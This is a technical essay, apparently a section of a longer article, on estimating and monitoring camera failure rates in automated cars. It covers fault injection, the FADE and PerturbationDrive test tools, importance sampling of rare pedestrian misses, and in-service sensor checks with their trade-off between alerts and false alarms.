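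This is an opinion piece without measurements, but the argument is sound for failures that are not too rare. If an unexpected combination causes a miss once per million miles, a fleet that drives 150 million miles will have about 150 such misses. The fleet is then a good way to discover the problem, provided that someone can recognise it from the logs and labels.

Fleets have also become much larger since the RAND calculation. By 2015, Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, over 200 times as many. In that distance, its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 expected from Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

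Although these figures are strong evidence about the whole vehicle, they are only weak evidence about its cameras. If the camera misses a pedestrian but lidar detects them, the car brakes and the camera's failure does not appear in the crash statistics. Waymo could count such cases by comparing the two sensors.

Tesla's cars rely on cameras, and many of the cars are privately owned, so their cameras age in ordinary use. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard shows nearly 2 billion miles driven in 2025 with its driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), and Carscoops reports that the total has passed 10 billion. At one miss per 50 million miles, a fleet would have had about 200 misses over 10 billion miles. But the system requires a fully attentive driver, who will often brake before a miss has any consequences, so the crash rate measures the car and driver together. Comparing that rate with other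 drivers' rates is also difficult because, as Electrek points out, Tesla counts crashes differently from the national data it uses.

A fleet of this size has almost certainly encountered many of the rare combinations that worry engineers, but whether engineers learn from them depends on what the cars record.

### What to log

For every trip, the car should record the sensor temperature, exposure time, gain, white-balance gains and any dropped frames. These few numbers per frame take up almost no space. The car should also record the camera's serial number and date of manufacture, the software version, and the date of any repair to the camera or windscreen. Without the serial number, an engineer cannot tell whether ten missed detections came from one camera or several.

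Raw images are affordable in short clips. The car can keep the last 10 seconds in memory, about 3.6 gigabytes for the 8-megapixel camera above, and save them when something suspicious happens. Useful triggers include:

- the driver brakes hard although the detector has reported nothing ahead
- a pedestrian first appears in the detector's output at a short distance
- lidar or radar registers an object where the camera detector reports none
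- a candidate's confidence score stays just below the threshold for several frames

Each clip should include the detector's candidate detections that scored below its threshold. The car also needs to save some clips at random, because triggers respond only to signs that someone has anticipated. The random clips show how the camera normally performs at each temperature, so engineers can tell whether the triggered clips are unusual.

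### Sampling by age and temperature

Ordinary driving produces very uneven data. Suppose that 50% of miles involve a camera up to 3 years old, 40% one that is 4 to 9 years old and 10% an older one. The sensor is below 50 °C in 80% of miles, between 50 and 70 °C in 18%, and hotter in 2%. If age and temperature are independent, 2,700 pedestrian crossings from ordinary driving would divide up as follows:

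| Camera age | Below 50 °C | 50–70 °C | Above 70 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 1,080 | 243 | 27 |
| 4 to 9 years | 864 | 194 | 22 |
| 10 years or more | 216 | 49 | 5 |

The oldest and hottest cameras, which are the most likely to fail, are tested on 5 crossings. Even if the detector finds all 5 pedestrians, its true miss rate with those cameras could be as high as 45%.

With the same total, the engineer could instead collect 300 crossings in each of the nine groups. The rule of three works for crossings as well as miles, so 300 without a miss give an upper bound of 1% for each group. The groups that are rare on the road will need staged crossings, with a dummy on a closed track and cameras from old customer cars. To relate the results to real traffic, the engineer multiplies each group's miss rate by its share of real crossings and adds up the products:

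$$\text{overall miss rate} = \sum_i (\text{share of crossings in group } i) \times (\text{miss rate in group } i)$$

The oldest and hottest group makes up 0.2% of crossings. At one crossing per 1,000 miles, a miss rate of up to 1% in this group adds at most one miss per 50 million miles. Ordinary driving would take about 150 million miles to provide the same 300 crossings.

Light can be a third dimension. In the earlier example, the detector missed one in ten dark-clothed pedestrians when the camera was hot and the light was difficult. Thirty staged crossings in those conditions would have a 96% chance of producing at least one miss. Staging works here because the engineer already suspects heat and difficult light. Finding an unsuspected combination requires ordinary driving or a systematic search.

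The 300 crossings in a group should be spread over many cameras, because a single camera may happen to be a good one. Ten crossings with each of 30 cameras are much better evidence than 300 with one. Each group's share has to come from customers' cars, because a test fleet in a heated garage has a different mix of ages and temperatures. If one group produces several misses, the engineer should run more crossings in that group at finer steps of temperature, to find where the misses begin and set a limit below that point.

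## Injecting faults and searching for rare failures

Staged crossings measure how often a detector misses a pedestrian in conditions that an engineer already suspects are a problem. Finding unsuspected conditions takes far more trials than a closed track allows, so most of the trials have to run on a computer. The engineer injects a camera fault, and a program varies the fault and the traffic in search of a dangerous outcome. Such a search can find within hours a failure that a fleet would take years to encounter, but estimating how often the failure would happen on the road takes a separate calculation.

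### Where to inject the fault

There are four points between the street and the car's decisions at which an engineer can inject a fault:

| Injection point | Example | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical camera | Heat the camera, or cover part of the lens | Limited to faults that someone can produce safely; slow and hard to repeat exactly |
| Raw image | Add dark electrons and hot pixels | Omits any effect missing from the sensor model |
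| Processed image | Add noise or blur to the finished colour image | Skips the ISP, which would have reshaped the fault |
| Detector's output | Delete a pedestrian from the list of objects | Skips the question of whether the camera fault would cause this error |

The processed image is the most convenient of the four, because almost all public driving datasets contain finished colour images. But noise added at this stage skips the ISP's noise reduction. If the noise in a raw image has a standard deviation of 9 units and the ISP replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, the standard deviation falls to 3 units. Neighbouring pixels then share six of the nine values in their averages, so the grain turns into soft blotches. The averaging also blurs the edge of the pedestrian's coat.

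A tester who adds 9 units of noise after the ISP makes the noise three times too strong and leaves the edge too sharp. Reducing the noise to 3 units corrects its strength, but the image still lacks the blotches and the blurred edge. Real noise reduction is more selective than a simple average, so its effect is even harder to imitate afterwards.

Adding equal noise across the finished image also puts too little of it in the shadows, where pedestrians in dark clothes are hardest to detect, because tone mapping amplifies noise more in dark areas. A common brightness curve raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power of 1/2.2. This curve is about 8 times as steep at 1% of full brightness as at 50%, so the same raw noise ends up about 8 times as strong on a dark coat as on a mid-grey wall.

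Injection into the raw image avoids these errors if the tester applies the faults in their physical order, with lens blur before sensor noise. A recorded raw image already contains noise, so blurring it also smooths noise that a real lens would not affect. The tester should start with the cleanest, brightest recordings available and add only the missing noise. For example, to turn a recording with 2 dark electrons per pixel into one with 100, the tester adds 98.

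#### A toolkit for finished images

Possenti and colleagues released a fault injection toolkit with their taxonomy. It has 41 routines for cameras: 15 for hardware faults, 13 for environmental ones, 4 for calibration, 6 for software and 3 for combinations. Faults that can vary in strength have four levels: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. The toolkit applies faults in bursts of consecutive frames and labels each frame with the fault's category, its severity and the affected part of the camera.

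A tester can make a burst last 5 frames or 50 and see when the tracker loses a pedestrian. The labels show which frames to compare with the originals.

The toolkit's weakness is that it injects faults directly into the images of Boreas, a public driving dataset, so it simulates even incomplete demosaicing on images that have already been demosaiced. For water inside the housing and salt corrosion, the routines reproduce only the effect on the image, without modeling the cause. This is enough to test whether a detector can cope with such images. To determine which severity level corresponds to a sensor at 85 °C, someone has to match the levels to measurements from a real camera.

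#### Separating the scene from the sensor

Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, present a simulator for robots that injects imperfections much earlier. It first renders the scene without noise or blur and then passes the result through a model of the sensor. For an ordinary camera, the brightness of a pixel is

$$I = \Gamma\left(\min\left(\int_\tau \phi \, dt,\ \mathrm{FWC}\right) + \mathcal{N}\right)$$

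Here φ is the incoming light, τ the exposure time and FWC the full-well capacity, which is the most charge a pixel can hold. N is the noise, and Γ covers all later processing, including the ISP. The simulator sums many rendered frames to approximate the integral, so moving objects blur as they would in a real exposure. It then adds noise, applies the gain, rounds the values and runs basic versions of demosaicing, noise reduction, tone mapping and compression.

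To simulate a hot camera, an engineer would have to add dark current, because the published list of effects for ordinary cameras includes shot noise and read noise but not dark current. Dark electrons collect alongside the photoelectrons and use up some of the pixel's capacity, so they belong inside the formula's integral. Jungerman and colleagues write that users can add fixed-pattern noise as well. They leave automatic white balance to future versions, so the simulator cannot yet reproduce a camera that corrects for orange light when the orange actually comes from a wall.

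The separation saves a lot of computing because one rendered scene can go through the sensor model at 25 °C, 45 °C, 65 °C and 85 °C without being rendered again. The simulator also renders only as many frames as the motion requires and interpolates the rest, which cut the time for one test scene from just over four hours to just under four minutes.

The saving lasts only until the car reacts. If the detector finds the pedestrian later at 85 °C, the car brakes later, and every following frame must be rendered again because it shows the street from a different position. Jungerman and colleagues have so far tested their simulator only on fixed camera paths, and their released dataset contains only indoor scenes.

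#### Starting from the detector's mistakes

The framework of Nascimento and colleagues changes the output of perception before it reaches the software that plans and controls the car's motion, and does not include the camera. It introduces six kinds of error, which they call hallucinations: missed detections, blind regions, nonexistent objects, late information, angular drift, and linear drift.

One study simulated automated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights while other cars drove across their path. Of 18,356 simulations, 8,695 had no injected error and 9,661 had one. Five of the six error types significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, linear drift, reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle but did not cause a statistically significant increase in collisions.

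The same test works for any combination of sensors and any detector, and it needs no rendered images, so thousands of runs are practical. But the engineer chooses the errors, so a run that hides a car for two seconds shows what the planner does without that information, not whether a hot camera would ever make the detector miss a car for that long. The study also covers only one traffic situation, in which a drifting position may matter less than it would for a pedestrian at the edge of a lane.

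An engineer can combine fault injection in raw images with fault injection at the detector's output. The engineer first uses altered raw images to measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian and for how many frames in a row, then injects misses with the same pattern at the output. The pattern has to include the long runs of missed frames. Nascimento and colleagues describe earlier statistical models that learn from recorded data how perception errors persist over time, and a carmaker could fit such a model to data from its own hot and ageing cameras.

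### Checking the fault model against a real camera

The parameters of a fault model are best estimated from a camera that has the fault. Jungerman and colleagues took this approach with a commercial lidar. They used a program to adjust the parameters until simulated measurements matched real ones, then tested the fitted model on a scene with a reflective sign. Modelling the sensor's pulse shape, saturation and glare reduced the typical depth error by about 1.5 metres.

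They also compared simulated and real measurements for four other kinds of sensor, and the results were mostly close. For an event camera, which reports changes in brightness instead of whole images, the simulated count of brightness increases differed from the real count by 1.5%, and the count of decreases differed by 5.8%. None of these comparisons covers an ordinary colour camera, so a carmaker would have to run its own comparison for that.

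In one of them, the team simulated a single-photon camera from ordinary colour video. The simulated pixels detected light at a rate of 0.221, compared with 0.229 in the real sensor. The team attributes the limit on accuracy to not knowing the white balance or brightness curve used to produce the video. Anyone who tries to turn finished driving images back into raw ones has the same problem.

The check for a hot camera can start with dark frames from the climate chamber. The engineer fits the model to frames taken at 25 °C, 45 °C and 85 °C and predicts those at 65 °C. The average and the spread both have to match, but a model can pass that test and still miss the hot pixels. If one pixel in 1,000 has 200 more dark electrons than the others, which are all alike, the standard deviation across the sensor is 6.3 electrons. A model that draws each pixel's dark signal from a normal distribution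 with this standard deviation matches both the average and the spread, but it practically never produces a pixel more than 40 electrons above average.

Simulated defects also have to respond to camera settings and stay in place from frame to frame. Gallon and colleagues point out that a real hot pixel gets brighter with longer exposure and higher gain. The simulator they used for a spacecraft approaching a comet can overwrite pixels with fixed values, which is simple but doesn't reproduce this effect. A pixel stuck at full brightness is too conspicuous at noon, and one set to a moderate value may be too faint at night. If a program scatters new bright pixels over every frame, it also gives the tracker a chance to recover that it wouldn't have with a real defect, which stays in place.

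For the last comparison, the engineer simulates hot photographs of the dummy from the cool ones described earlier, then compares the detector's confidence scores on the simulated and real hot photographs. Suppose that heat lowers the score by 0.040 in the real images but by only 0.025 in the simulated ones. For the earlier pedestrian with an average score of 0.62, this small difference means the simulation would predict about 8 missed frames in 10,000 when the real figure is 38.

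A model that passes with one camera may fail with the next, so the engineer should fit it on some cameras and test it on others. Checking the simulated images after processing them with the car's own ISP settings is also worthwhile, because an error in the raw noise may become visible only after noise reduction.

### How FADE searches

Even a single fault has too many variations to test them all. Streaks of rain on a lens, for example, can vary in number, length, angle and transparency, and the traffic can vary too. Tian and colleagues built FADE to search these variations automatically. They used it to test Apollo, an automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that combines cameras with lidar.

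FADE has models of 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. For each fault it proceeds as follows:

1. It generates 100 traffic scenarios based on recorded human driving. Other road users have to start within sensor range, share a stretch of road with the test car and move at realistic speeds.
2. It runs each scenario without the fault. If the healthy car already breaks a safety rule, FADE does not use the scenario to test the fault.
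3. It creates four random versions of the fault and runs the same scenario with each.
4. It scores every version by how much risk it adds and how far it pushes the car off its original path.
5. It combines and changes the best versions to produce new ones, and repeats the process until the best four stay the same for three generations.

The comparison in step 2 is important because a simulated car can crash even with a perfect camera. A tester who counted every crash would attribute some to camera faults that did not cause them.

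FADE measures added risk by estimating the time left before a collision throughout each run and comparing the smallest values. If the smallest value is 4 seconds for the healthy car and 1.5 seconds for the faulty one, the added risk is 2.5 seconds. FADE measures the deviation by adding up the distances between the two cars' positions at each time step.

These scores guide the search even before a fault causes a crash. If FADE scored only whether the car crashed, almost all versions of a mild fault would get the same score, and the search would have no direction. A version that makes the car brake half a second late is worth developing further, even if it doesn't cause a crash.

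Step 5 is a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It represents each version of a fault as a list of numbers, mixes the numbers of two good versions, and randomly changes some of them. Since there are two goals, it looks for versions that no other version beats on both. For example, it can keep both a version that adds a lot of risk but little deviation and one that adds little risk but a lot of deviation.

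FADE counts four kinds of safety violation: colliding, getting in another road user's way, speeding or running a red light, and failing to reach a destination that the car reached without the fault. It attributes violations in a scenario to a fault only if more than five versions of that fault caused a violation. This protects against flukes, but it could also discard failures that occur only in a very narrow range of settings, which a search for rare failures should keep.

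### What FADE found

Tian and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times. These are the average numbers of violations per 100 scenarios for the nine most harmful camera faults:

| Camera fault | Violations |
|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Internal scatter (colour noise from a faulty ISP) | 33.3 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 |
| External scatter (mud spots on the lens) | 24.9 |
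| Snow on the lens | 22.6 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| White balance shift | 9.4 |

The other seven camera faults caused fewer than three violations each. They include dust, ice and mist on the lens, dirt inside the camera, and a shifted or turned camera. Lidar faults caused far more, between 51 and 95 each. Turning the lidar caused 95 violations, compared with 0.6 for turning the camera, because Apollo measures distance mainly with the lidar.

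The result for a turned camera therefore does not apply to a car that estimates distance from the camera's angle. The high numbers for noise and blur are more worrying for vision-based systems, because these faults caused violations even when the car had a working lidar.

FADE does not model dark current or hot pixels. Internal scatter is the closest to the noise of a hot camera, but it has a different cause, and the search could choose the most damaging strength within the permitted range. The 33.3 violations mean that the search could find harmful noise in about a third of the scenarios. They do not measure how often a noisy camera would endanger someone in traffic. A violation can also be a car that stops and blocks traffic, and Tian and colleagues did not rate how severe the violations were.

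#### A different noise model, a different result

To judge their fault models, Tian and colleagues also ran FADE's search with image alterations from an existing benchmark. The scenarios and the search were the same, so any difference must come mainly from the way the two sets of models alter the data:

| Fault | Benchmark's model | FADE's model |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 18.6 | 33.3 |
| Overexposure | 9.6 | 28.1 |
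| Blur | 18.5 | 25.0 |
| Mist or fog | 0.3 | 0.2 |

They take the higher numbers as evidence that FADE is more effective. It does find more violations, but an unrealistically harsh model can do that too. Without measurements from a damaged camera, we can't tell whether 18.6 or 33.3 is closer to the truth. The table is better evidence of how much the choice of model matters, since changing the model nearly doubled the count for noise and almost tripled it for overexposure.

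#### Searching against drawing at random

To test the search itself, Tian and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with random sampling, giving both methods the same number of fault versions in the same scenarios. The genetic algorithm found more violations for both camera and lidar faults. Random sampling identified every type of lidar fault that could cause a violation, but it missed some of the critical camera faults.

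This is expected, because almost any serious lidar fault disturbed Apollo, so a harmful one could be found by chance. Harmful camera faults were rarer, which left the search more room to improve on chance. The search should help even more with still rarer failures, such as a pedestrian missed only when a hot camera and a wrong white balance coincide, provided the risk score starts to rise before the failure.

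FADE in its present form would not test that combination. It mostly injects one fault at a time, and combines faults only when they have a common cause and affect both kinds of sensor, as when strong light dazzles the camera and the lidar together. Tian and colleagues justify this by saying that simultaneous sensor faults are rare. That is reasonable for a cracked lens and a loose lidar, but a ten-year-old camera can easily be hot, scratched and yellowed at once. Adding such combinations would mainly require giving the genetic algorithm longer lists of numbers and more computing time.

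#### Trying the faults on a real car

Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce violations from the simulation on a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of the other road users. They selected ten violations for each of the five faults and repeated the selection five times.

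| Fault on the real car | Violations reproduced, average | Range over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | 60% | 50–70% |
| Spots on the lens | 62% | 50–70% |
| Turned lidar | 82% | 70–90% |
| Moved lidar | 80% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | 92% | 80–100% |

This check is valuable because few teams test simulated failures on a real vehicle. About 40% of the camera failures did not occur on the real car. With 50 trials for each fault, the true share of reproducible failures with a covered lens could be from about 46% to 74%.

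The team could not detect failures that the simulator misses, because they tested only faults that had caused violations in simulation and would not damage the car. A better check would add some cases with no violations in simulation, to see whether the real car also drives safely in them. The physical faults were also easy to apply and remove, unlike heat damage or ten years of wear, so a carmaker would need old cameras to repeat the test for ageing.

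### What PerturbationDrive adds

*PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a testing tool by Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, who also compared SegFormer with DAVE-2. The tool has 38 static image alterations, which change each frame independently. It adds alterations that move, alterations aimed at important parts of the image, and a search over combinations of roads and alterations.

The moving alterations include raindrops that stick to the lens, slide down and merge. Because a droplet can cover a pedestrian for many frames in a row, the tool is better suited to testing trackers than one that treats each frame separately, where droplets would jump to new places and cover the pedestrian only now and then.

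The tool can target an alteration by calculating which pixels most influence the network's output and changing only those. Real scratches and hot pixels are not targeted this way, so the result is a worst case. It can still help an engineer decide which areas of a windscreen to inspect most carefully. The tool can also alter the same number of pixels at random, and the difference between the two results shows how much position matters.

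For a quick test, the tool starts with a weak alteration and makes it stronger until the car fails. An engineer could replace the five strength levels with sensor temperatures and look for the lowest temperature at which the car leaves its lane or hits something. Each temperature would need more than one run because noise is random, and the car may fail at 65 °C but pass at 75 °C by chance.

The full search varies four numbers: how many turns the road has, how sharply it curves, the type of alteration and its strength. Genetic algorithms work best if similar numbers have similar effects, but alteration types such as "blur" and "fog" have no natural order, so Leonhard and colleagues ran 2,450 simulations with DAVE-2 and ranked 49 alterations by the damage they did. The ranking may not suit another driving system, since in their earlier comparison the same alteration could be harmless to one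 network and disastrous for another.

By default, the search runs up to 7,500 simulated drives of 30 seconds each, or 62.5 hours of driving. Among other things, it looks for drives in which the car strays far from the centre of its lane. It also favours drives that take longer to fail, which is an odd choice if the aim is to find the most dangerous cases.

The tool changes finished frames, and people set the maximum strength of each static alteration by eye, as in the earlier comparison. Even the lowest of the five evenly spaced levels could therefore be stronger than anything a hot or ageing camera produces in ten years.

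### Finding the most likely failure

FADE and PerturbationDrive search for harmful cases without accounting for how likely they are. The worst case they find may require a combination of heat, damage and traffic that no car will ever encounter. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance systems, also accounts for likelihood in its search.

A program controls the disturbances in a simulation step by step, for example the noise in each frame and the movements of a pedestrian. It receives a large reward if the car fails and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so adding the penalties corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. Over many runs, the program learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

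Suppose the noise in each of five frames follows a normal distribution. A noise value of z standard deviations adds a penalty of z²/2 points, apart from a constant. The program has found two ways to make the car brake too late. One needs noise of 4 standard deviations in a single frame, which adds 8 points. The other needs 1.5 standard deviations in all five frames, which adds 5 × 1.125, or about 5.6 points. The second is about 11 times as likely (e^2.4), and none of its frames looks unusual on its own.

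This makes the method well suited to hot cameras, where the danger is modest noise that persists across frames. A search for the largest possible disturbance would have concentrated on single bad frames.

The calculation assumes that noise is independent from frame to frame, but heat makes it correlated. The program therefore has to control the temperature as well as the noise, and the penalty has to reflect how often the camera reaches that temperature. If the probabilities are wrong, the program will report an unlikely failure as the most likely one.

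Even with the right probabilities, finding the most likely failure is not enough to estimate the total failure rate. There may be thousands of slightly different failures, which together may be far more frequent than the most likely one alone.

### From failures to a frequency

FADE's comparison does not count one advantage of random sampling. If the program draws faults and traffic as often as they occur on the road, the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the real failure rate. In a search, that share is no longer a valid estimate, because the program favours runs that are likely to fail. Importance sampling restores the estimate by correcting for how much the program favoured those runs.

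Let f(x) be the probability density of conditions x on the road, and q(x) the density from which the program actually draws. If q makes some condition 1,000 times as common as it is in reality, each failure there should count for only a thousandth. After n runs, the estimated probability of failure is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The indicator 1_fail is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives every possible failure some chance of being drawn.

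#### The pedestrian at 0.62

The earlier pedestrian example makes a good test because the exact probability of a miss is known. The pedestrian's score has an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the detection threshold is 0.50. Let x be the number of standard deviations by which the score falls below its average. Then x follows a standard normal distribution, and the detector misses the pedestrian when x is above 4, which has probability p = 0.0000317.

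With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

For a relative error of 10%, n has to be about 100/p, or 3.2 million runs. On average only about 100 of them would be failures.

Now let the program draw x from a normal distribution around 4, with the same standard deviation of 1. Half the runs fail. The weight of each failure is

$$\frac{f(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}$$

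A failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at x = 5 as only 0.000006, because such a low score is much rarer in reality. To find the error of the estimate, one needs the average squared weight, counting runs that do not fail as zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{fail}}\left(\frac{f}{q}\right)^2\right] = e^{16}\,\Phi(-8) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

This is about 5.5 times p². Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.5 per run, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 4.5/0.1² = 450 runs. At one minute per run, importance sampling would take seven and a half hours, compared with six years for plain sampling.

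An imperfect choice of q still saves many runs. Drawing scores around 6 instead of 4 would put nearly every run in the failure region, but mostly at scores that hardly ever occur. The program would then need about 3,200 runs, seven times as many as with 4 but still a thousand times fewer than with plain sampling.

#### A hot camera in difficult light

The same calculation works with categories. In the earlier road-testing example, the camera was hot and the light difficult in 0.02% of miles, and the detector then missed one dark-clothed pedestrian in ten. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 crossings and makes half of them hot and difficult. Each miss in that half has a weight of 0.0002/0.5, or 0.0004. With 50 misses, the estimate is

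$$\frac{50 \times 0.0004}{1{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

The estimated miss rate is one per 50,000 crossings. At one crossing per 1,000 miles, this agrees with the earlier figure of one miss per 50 million miles. The estimate has a relative error of about 14%, which plain sampling would have needed about 2.6 million simulated crossings to achieve.

The other 500 crossings represent ordinary conditions, so each has a weight of about 2. One miss among them would add 0.002 to the estimate and make it 100 times as high. Even if there are no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the miss rate in ordinary conditions, which is 300 times the estimate for the hot camera. The 14% error therefore applies to misses caused by heat in difficult light, not to misses in general.

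### What breaks the estimate

An estimate with a small statistical error can still be far off if its assumptions are wrong. If the score in the pedestrian example has a standard deviation of 0.036 instead of 0.03, the true miss rate is about 14 times the estimate. More runs will reduce the statistical error but won't correct the estimate, because the program uses the same mistaken f to calculate every weight.

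For a camera, f has to describe how often each combination of heat, age, light and traffic occurs. The temperature logs described earlier are the best source. The tails of f matter most but have the least data. If only three cars in the log reached 85 °C at dusk, the estimated frequency of that condition is little more than a guess, and so is any failure rate that depends on it.

#### A second way to fail

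Suppose the detector also fails when x is below −3, perhaps because an unusually bright image saturates. This second region has a probability of 0.00135, so the total failure rate is about 44 times the first estimate. A program that draws samples around 4 will almost never produce a value below −3, so it will report 0.00003 with an error of 10% and give no sign that it missed the second region.

The usual remedy is to draw from a mixture, with some runs around 4, some around −3 and some from the ordinary distribution f. The runs from f also limit the weights: if they make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10. But the engineer has to know about the region around −3 to include it. Among 450 runs, the 45 from f would have only a 6% chance of landing there by chance.

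Search methods are most useful here. The engineer can run FADE or adaptive stress testing many times from different starting points, group the failures by cause, and then sample around each group. Genetic algorithms tend to keep finding failures similar to their first, so it helps to reward the search for finding different ones. No number of searches can prove that the list of failures is complete, so a careful engineer reports the frequency of the failures found but does not present it as the system's failure rate.

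#### Too many random numbers

Unlike the pedestrian example, which has one variable, a camera image has millions. If the program shifts 100 independent noise values by half a standard deviation each, the weights of ordinary runs will typically differ by a factor of 150 or more. A handful of runs then determine the whole estimate, which would become useless if the program shifted the noise in every pixel.

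The engineer should therefore shift only the few variables that matter most, such as temperature, light and distance, and leave the random noise in each pixel as it is. Since pixel noise still varies from run to run, several runs at the same temperature are useful. A simple check is to see how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. If one failure out of 200 contributes half the total, the engineer needs more runs or a better q.

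#### An unrealistic simulator

Importance sampling estimates how often the simulated car fails. About 40% of the simulated camera failures that Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce on a real car did not occur there. Multiplying a simulated failure rate by 0.6 would correct for these false failures but not for real failures that the simulator leaves out, and leaving out real failures is the more dangerous error.

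An engineer cannot stage enough crossings to check a very low miss rate by counting misses, and should instead compare confidence scores from real and simulated crossings. The staged crossings should cover a few dozen conditions, including some that appear safe in simulation.

To estimate the miss rate to within a factor of two, the simulator has to get the pedestrian's average score right to within about 0.005. If the simulated average is 0.62 but the real one is 0.61, the true miss rate is about four times the estimate.

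## Monitoring the camera in service

Tests before sale cover only the cameras and conditions that engineers chose. After sale, each car must itself detect when its camera no longer delivers usable images, and respond in time. Several checks can run while the car drives, but each covers only part of the path from the street to the detector. The best-documented failure of such a check involves Tesla's cars and was caused by glare, fog and dust, not a broken camera.

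### Checks on the image sensor

Some sensors have shielded pixels for subtracting the average dark signal, and these pixels can also be used to monitor that signal. If each pixel collects 100 dark electrons and the read noise is 3 electrons, a single reading varies by about 10 electrons, but averaging 10,000 pixels reduces the random error to about 0.1 electrons.

The shielded pixels usually lie along the edge of the chip, which may be cooler than the middle. If the edge is 5 °C cooler and dark current doubles every 7 °C, the shielded pixels average 61 dark-current electrons when the middle pixels average 100. Subtracting 61 from the middle pixels leaves 39 electrons, about as many as the pedestrian's dark coat yielded in the dusk example. The shielded pixels also receive no light, so they cannot reveal a blurred lens or a dirty windscreen.

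A high dark signal can come from heat or from ageing, and the sensor's thermometer helps to separate the two. Suppose the factory measurements predict 30 electrons at the temperature shown, but the shielded pixels average 60. Either the sensor has changed or the thermometer reads 7 °C too low, which is only slightly more than the 6 °C error that Padilla allows for. A single reading is therefore weak evidence of ageing. A gap that widens over months at the same indicated temperature is better evidence. A few hundred new hot pixels outside the shielded area would not affect this average.

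Finding those takes a dark frame or a lot of driving. Most driving cameras have no shutter, so they can take a dark frame only when the car is in darkness, such as in a closed garage. The best time is just after the driver has parked and the lights have gone out, while the camera is still warm. By morning it has cooled, and the hot pixel from the earlier example, which had 200 dark electrons at 67 °C, has only 10.

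A car can detect pixel defects while driving by averaging many frames, because the scene changes while a defect stays at the same pixel. Suppose a pixel reads 20 electrons too high, and the difference between a pixel and its neighbours normally varies by 100 electrons from one scene to the next. Averaging that difference over 10,000 unrelated frames, or one per second for just under three hours, reduces the variation to 1 electron, which makes the 20-electron error easy to detect.

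The limit for calling a pixel defective has to be strict because there are so many pixels. With normally distributed errors, a limit of 3 standard deviations would flag about 11,000 healthy pixels on an 8-megapixel sensor, while a limit of 5 would flag about 2. Even then, the defect map may include pixels behind a speck of dirt, because dirt can stay in place just as a defect does. A map from winter driving will also omit pixels that become bright only in summer, so the car needs separate maps for different temperatures.

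### Checks on the picture

A simple sharpness check measures how strongly neighbouring pixels differ. Fog, a defocused lens, a dirty windscreen and a blank wall all lower this measure, so one image is rarely enough to identify the cause. Over several seconds, dirt stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves behind it. Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than near ones, whereas a defocused lens blurs everything beyond a few metres about equally.

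A check that compares the image only with recent ones can miss slow changes. If the image loses 0.02% of its contrast per day as the glass in front of the camera degrades, it never looks noticeably worse than it did a week earlier, but about half the contrast is gone after ten years. The car therefore has to keep the factory measurements as a fixed reference. Blockage checks can also miss a thin film on the windscreen, because they tend to detect dark or featureless areas and the film produces neither.

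Where the views of two cameras overlap, the car can compare the brightness, colour, sharpness and position of the same object in both images. This is a good way to detect a fault in one camera, provided the software corrects for differences in lens and viewpoint. With only two cameras, the car cannot tell from a mismatch which one is faulty. The comparison may also miss problems that affect both cameras, for example when they sit behind the same windscreen and are both hot, ten years old and facing a low sun.

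Lidar and radar do not share most of these weaknesses. If lidar repeatedly detects pedestrians several metres before the camera detector does, the camera or its detector has probably deteriorated. The comparison works only where both sensors have a clear view and the lidar has enough range, and it cannot check the camera's colour. It is also unavailable on cars without these sensors, which depend most on their cameras.

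### Missed degradation and false alarms

Every check needs a limit at which it raises an alert. Suppose the car gives each trip a degradation score. On trips with a clear view, the score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On trips with a degraded view, it averages 3 with the same standard deviation. Of 10,000 trips, 50 have a degraded view. If the scores follow normal distributions, three possible limits give these results:

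| Alert above a score of | Degraded trips without an alert (of 50) | False alarms (of 9,950) | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 665 | 7% |
| 2.5 | 15 | 62 | 36% |
| 3.5 | 35 | 2 | 87% |

With the lowest limit, a driver who makes two trips a day gets about one false alarm a week and will probably learn to ignore the alert. With the highest, nearly all alerts are correct, but the driver gets no warning on 35 of the 50 degraded trips. Even the middle limit produces more false alarms than correct alerts, because clear trips are much more common than degraded ones.

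A better check can reduce both false alarms and missed degradation, whereas moving the limit reduces one only by increasing the other. If the car adds a second, equally good measure with independent errors, the gap between the two averages grows from 3 standard deviations to 3√2, or about 4.2. With the limit at 2.5, false alarms stay at 62, but the number of degraded trips without an alert falls from 15 to 2.

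Waiting for more frames also makes a check more reliable, but it delays the alert. A car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in 3 seconds, and the driver then still has to look up, understand the situation and brake. A correct alert counts as a success in the table even if it arrives a second before the crash, when it is too late to help.

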